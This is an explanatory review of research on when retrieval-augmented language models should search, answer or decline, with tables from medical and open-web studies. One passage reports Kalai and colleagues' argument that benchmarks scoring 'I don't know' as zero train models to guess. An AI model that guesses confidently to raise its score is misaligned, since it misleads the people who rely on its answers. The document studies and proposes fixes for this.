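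For many specialist questions, popularity is a poor guide to whether a search is needed. Ceftriaxone is a well-known drug, so the rule might skip the search, and the model might then recall the outdated 250 mg dose. The rule also doesn't account for whether the search succeeded. Where retrieval turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the retrieved paragraph contained the right answer only 14% of the time, compared with 88% where retrieval corrected a wrong answer. A system that checked the paragraph before using it could have avoided many of those errors.

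### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs *c* points and abstention scores zero. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

When a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, as in the Omniscience Index, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. When a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a right one gains, the threshold is 80%.

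Most tests set *c* to zero, so even a wild guess has a better expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They argue that training and selecting models for high scores on such tests produces models that guess. Search doesn't remove this incentive, because when it finds nothing, guessing still has a better expected score than declining to answer.

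Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions and subtracting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. This is the same rule, solved for the penalty instead of the threshold. A threshold of 75% means a penalty of three points, and 90% means nine. They want to add these instructions to existing tests such as SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing. Stating the threshold also lets one model do well at every threshold, by answering more often when the threshold is low. Otherwise, a model that often declines and one that rarely does can each score best under some penalty.

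Searching and declining are connected decisions. The next table uses an invented case in which *b* is 0.60, *h* is 0.05 and a wrong answer loses four points.

| Chance of being right closed-book | Chance with retrieval | Average score, closed-book | Average score, with retrieval | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 0.75 | 0.66 | Answer from memory |
| 75% | 86% | −0.25 | 0.31 | Search, then answer |
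| 40% | 74% | −2.00 | −0.30 | Decline, unless the search settles the matter |

In the last row, retrieval nearly doubles the chance of a right answer but still leaves it below 80%. Searching may still be worthwhile, because the model can decide whether to answer after reading the results. If it could tell perfectly which of its answers were right, it would give only those, answering 74% of these questions and averaging 0.74 points. If it couldn't tell at all, the search would be wasted. Much of the value of a search therefore depends on how well a model can judge its own answers.

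### Whether models can tell what they know

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, though most predicted their successes better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, although the Claude models improved. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed.

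The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of how likely they were to be right, so the poor decisions came from inaccurate estimates. For example, a model that puts its chance of being right at 90% when it is really 60% will answer despite a four-point penalty for wrong answers, and will lose a point per question on average. Experience of failure made some models less overconfident and improved their decisions, but others hardly changed.

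Asking a model to rate something other than its confidence may give a better estimate of whether its answer is right. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other measures, including the effort the task took and their ability to do it. They scored each measure on how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every right answer received a better rating than every wrong one.

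Effort was usually the best predictor of failure, especially on tasks that required reasoning. On tasks that mainly required recall, confidence and ability were more often the best predictors, probably because a model can produce a false date with as little effort as a true one. Failures were also easier to predict on recall tasks than on tasks that required multi-step reasoning, which is encouraging for closed-book questions about single facts.

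In another experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline difficult questions. The table shows the share of attempted questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Had to answer | Could decline | Considered its confidence first | Considered confidence, effort and ability first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.6% | 45.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 41.5% |
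| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 45.7% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.8% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 27.7% | 29.0% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 29.3% |

Considering all three measures helped every model, but if one point were deducted for each wrong answer, only DeepSeek and Gemini would finish above zero. The other four would score higher by declining every question. The questions included mathematics and coding as well as factual recall, so a purely factual set might give better results.

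Gemini and the open models gave more informative ratings when they considered effort or ability, yet Gemini still declined very few of the questions it would have missed. This can fit with the finding that models act rationally on their estimates, because a model can rank its answers well and still rate nearly all of them too highly. If it gives its safest answers a 10 and its riskiest an 8, answering everything is consistent with its ratings.

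A developer can correct for this without retraining the model by testing it on a few hundred questions with known answers, measuring how often it is right at each rating, and setting the cut-off from those frequencies. Answers rated 8, for example, might be right 45% of the time. The cut-off needs rechecking whenever the model, the field or the documents change.

### Searching too much and reading too little

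Training can teach a model to search even when it doesn't need to. *SAAS* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for correct final answers searched on every question they could have answered from memory. Training that also accounted for what the model already knew reduced the search rate on those questions to 60.6%.

Unnecessary searches are especially harmful when a question has no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others relied on a false assumption, such as that tigers lay eggs, or left out necessary information, such as which Georgia was meant.

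When models could run up to ten searches per question, their average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B. The average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%.

One reason for the fall may be that people write down what they know far more often than what nobody knows. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Six of the models correctly declined about 90% of the time or more when all the evidence indicated there was no answer, but only 36–57% of the time when misleading documents were at least as common as those indicating no answer.

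Xie and colleagues also measured the computing cost of each correct outcome, whether a right answer or a justified abstention:

cost = (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) / correct outcomes

Search doubled the cost per correct outcome on average, from 382 to 765. For o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while abstention kept getting worse. A version of o4-mini built for long research tasks had a cost of 38,900 per correct outcome, 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search.

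Adding examples of justified abstentions to the prompt raised the share of unanswerable questions that six models correctly declined from 50.2% to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%, and the cost per correct outcome fell by a fifth. If both kinds of error matter equally, the examples are worth including when more than about 12% of users' questions have no answer. In Kucia and Gawlik's study of a university chatbot, 49% of students' questions had no answer on any fixed page.

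A model can also search many times without opening the useful document. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) found that agents often didn't open the relevant paper even when it appeared near the top of their results. A read-first version of the agents made more searches for evidence, but the number of questions on which it opened the right paper changed only slightly. Overall accuracy stayed the same, although the two versions got different questions right.

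The number of searches is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a system is. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared four agents on 200 difficult questions on the open web. GLM 5.1 answered 64.0% correctly with about 65 searches and page visits per question, while DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 61.5% with 81. Agents that found more of the necessary evidence, as judged by another model, were more accurate. Four agents are too few for a firm conclusion, but an agent that stops when it has the evidence seems better than one that makes a fixed number of searches.

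### Weighing the evidence for each option

Seo, Cho and Kim (2026), in *MedJudgeRAG*, trained small models to judge the retrieved passages before answering a multiple-choice question:

1. A retriever finds five documents in medical textbooks and PubMed.
2. For each answer option, the model cites the relevant evidence and decides whether the documents support the option, contradict it or are insufficient.
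3. If the documents support an option, the model chooses it. If they only contradict some options, it eliminates those and uses its own knowledge to choose among the rest. If they are insufficient for every option, it answers from memory.

Suppose a model is asked how to treat gonorrhoea in a patient allergic to cephalosporins, and the retrieved passage says only that such patients can't take them. The model would use the passage to rule out the cephalosporins ceftriaxone and cefixime, but would rely on memory to recognise gentamicin with azithromycin as the right choice.

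To train the models, Seo and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write out this process for 5,500 exam questions without seeing the correct answers. They kept about 3,500 examples that were consistent and reached the right answer.

| Model and exam | Closed-book | Ordinary retrieval | MedJudgeRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MedQA | 60.6% | 49.9% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, MedMCQA | 54.9% | 45.6% | 57.3% |
| Mistral 7B, MedQA | 52.6% | 50.6% | 60.9% |
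| Mistral 7B, MedMCQA | 46.3% | 41.6% | 50.2% |

Ordinary retrieval lowered Llama's score by 10.8 points on MedQA and 9.3 on MedMCQA. With the same documents, MedJudgeRAG scored 6.3 points higher than closed-book answering on MedQA and 2.5 points higher on MedMCQA.

Some of that improvement may come from training on similar questions rather than from better use of documents. Unlike the models they were compared with, the MedJudgeRAG models were trained on exam questions from the same two sets, with worked reasoning from a much stronger model. A closed-book model with similar training might also have improved. The comparison with ordinary retrieval has the same weakness, though its gaps of 9 to 17 points are harder to explain by exam practice alone.

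The method needs a moderate amount of extra computing. Training took 10 to 12 hours on two consumer graphics cards, in addition to the cost of GPT-5.1's examples. The model also has to write a judgement on every option before it answers. The training examples included a structured list of medical facts from the documents and how they were related, but the models usually did better when they skipped this list at test time. Writing it out made answers longer, and in one setting Mistral failed to choose an option on 431 of 4,183 questions.

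### Writing the missing passages

MedRGAG, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Retrieval to Generation*, fills gaps in the retrieved documents with text that a model writes from memory. The system has five steps:

1. It retrieves five passages from textbooks and Wikipedia.
2. GPT-4o-mini summarises what is useful in each passage and names three important things they leave out.
3. Llama 3.1 8B writes a short background document on each missing point, plus two on the question as a whole.
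4. GPT-4o-mini chooses up to five of the ten documents, aiming to cover everything the question requires without repetition.
5. A third model, the reader, answers from the chosen documents.

The results are averages over five sets of medical questions.

| Reader | Closed-book | Ordinary retrieval | MedRGAG | Gain over closed-book (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% | 60.1% | 71.1% | 10.3 |
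| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 65.0% | 71.4% | 4.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.9% | 57.2% | 69.3% | 12.4 |

Most of the gain came from the generated documents. On MedQA, Qwen scored 62.4% closed-book, 63.5% without the generated documents and 72.9% without the retrieved ones. The full system scored 75.6%, so adding the retrieved documents raised the score by only 2.7 points.

Weaker readers may have benefited from the knowledge of stronger models. Llama wrote the background documents for all three readers, including itself, and gained the least from them. GPT-4o-mini, which chose what to write about and what to keep, may also have passed on some of its knowledge. Having GPT-4o-mini answer the questions itself would have been simpler and possibly as accurate, but Li and colleagues didn't report how well it would have done.

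The system makes about 13 model calls per question, where ordinary retrieval needs one: five to summarise the passages, one to find the gaps, five to write documents, one to choose among them and one to answer. It also weakens one of the main reasons for using retrieval, because a doctor can't check an answer against a background document that a model wrote from memory, even if that document may help another model answer.

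### Shifting weight between memory and document

The decoding method from Jin and colleagues, introduced earlier, shifts an answer towards the document or towards memory when they disagree. When users ask for the true answer, this protects against false documents but slightly lowers accuracy when the documents are correct. With false documents, Qwen3 32B's average accuracy rose from 17% to 66%, close to the 70% the model reached closed-book on the same questions. With correct documents, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 82.3%.

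Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the documents are wrong. Qwen3 gained about 48 points and lost 2.4, so the method helps overall if more than about 5% of questions come with a false document. For the other four models, the threshold is between 9% and 15%. A hospital's maintained guidelines should contain fewer errors than that, so the method seems better suited to documents from unreliable sources.

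At each step, the method averages its closed-book probabilities over three differently worded prompts and runs two more prompts that include the document, so it needs five computations where ordinary decoding needs one. Before it starts, it also writes short trial answers from memory and from the document. The developer must be able to change the model's probabilities while it writes, which is possible with open models but generally not through a company's API.

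### Small models and strong ones

The models that answered the questions in the MedJudgeRAG and MedRGAG tests had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Jin and colleagues tested nothing larger than 32 billion. These results don't show that the best models of late 2026 would gain anything.

Gains may be smaller with stronger models. MedJudgeRAG improved most over ordinary retrieval where retrieval had done the most harm, and retrieval may harm a stronger model less. A stronger model may also weigh each option in its reasoning without special training. MedRGAG's generated passages would add little if the model that reads them can already recall more than the model that writes them. Kim and colleagues' query rewriting and filtering did help a larger model, GPT-4o, but on only two of five exam sets.

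Strong models can still benefit from judging evidence better. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, telling large models to put well-known facts ahead of the documents roughly halved the share of correct answers lost to planted errors, with no training or extra model calls. Any more elaborate method should have to beat that instruction on the same model, and none of these three has yet been compared with it on a leading model.
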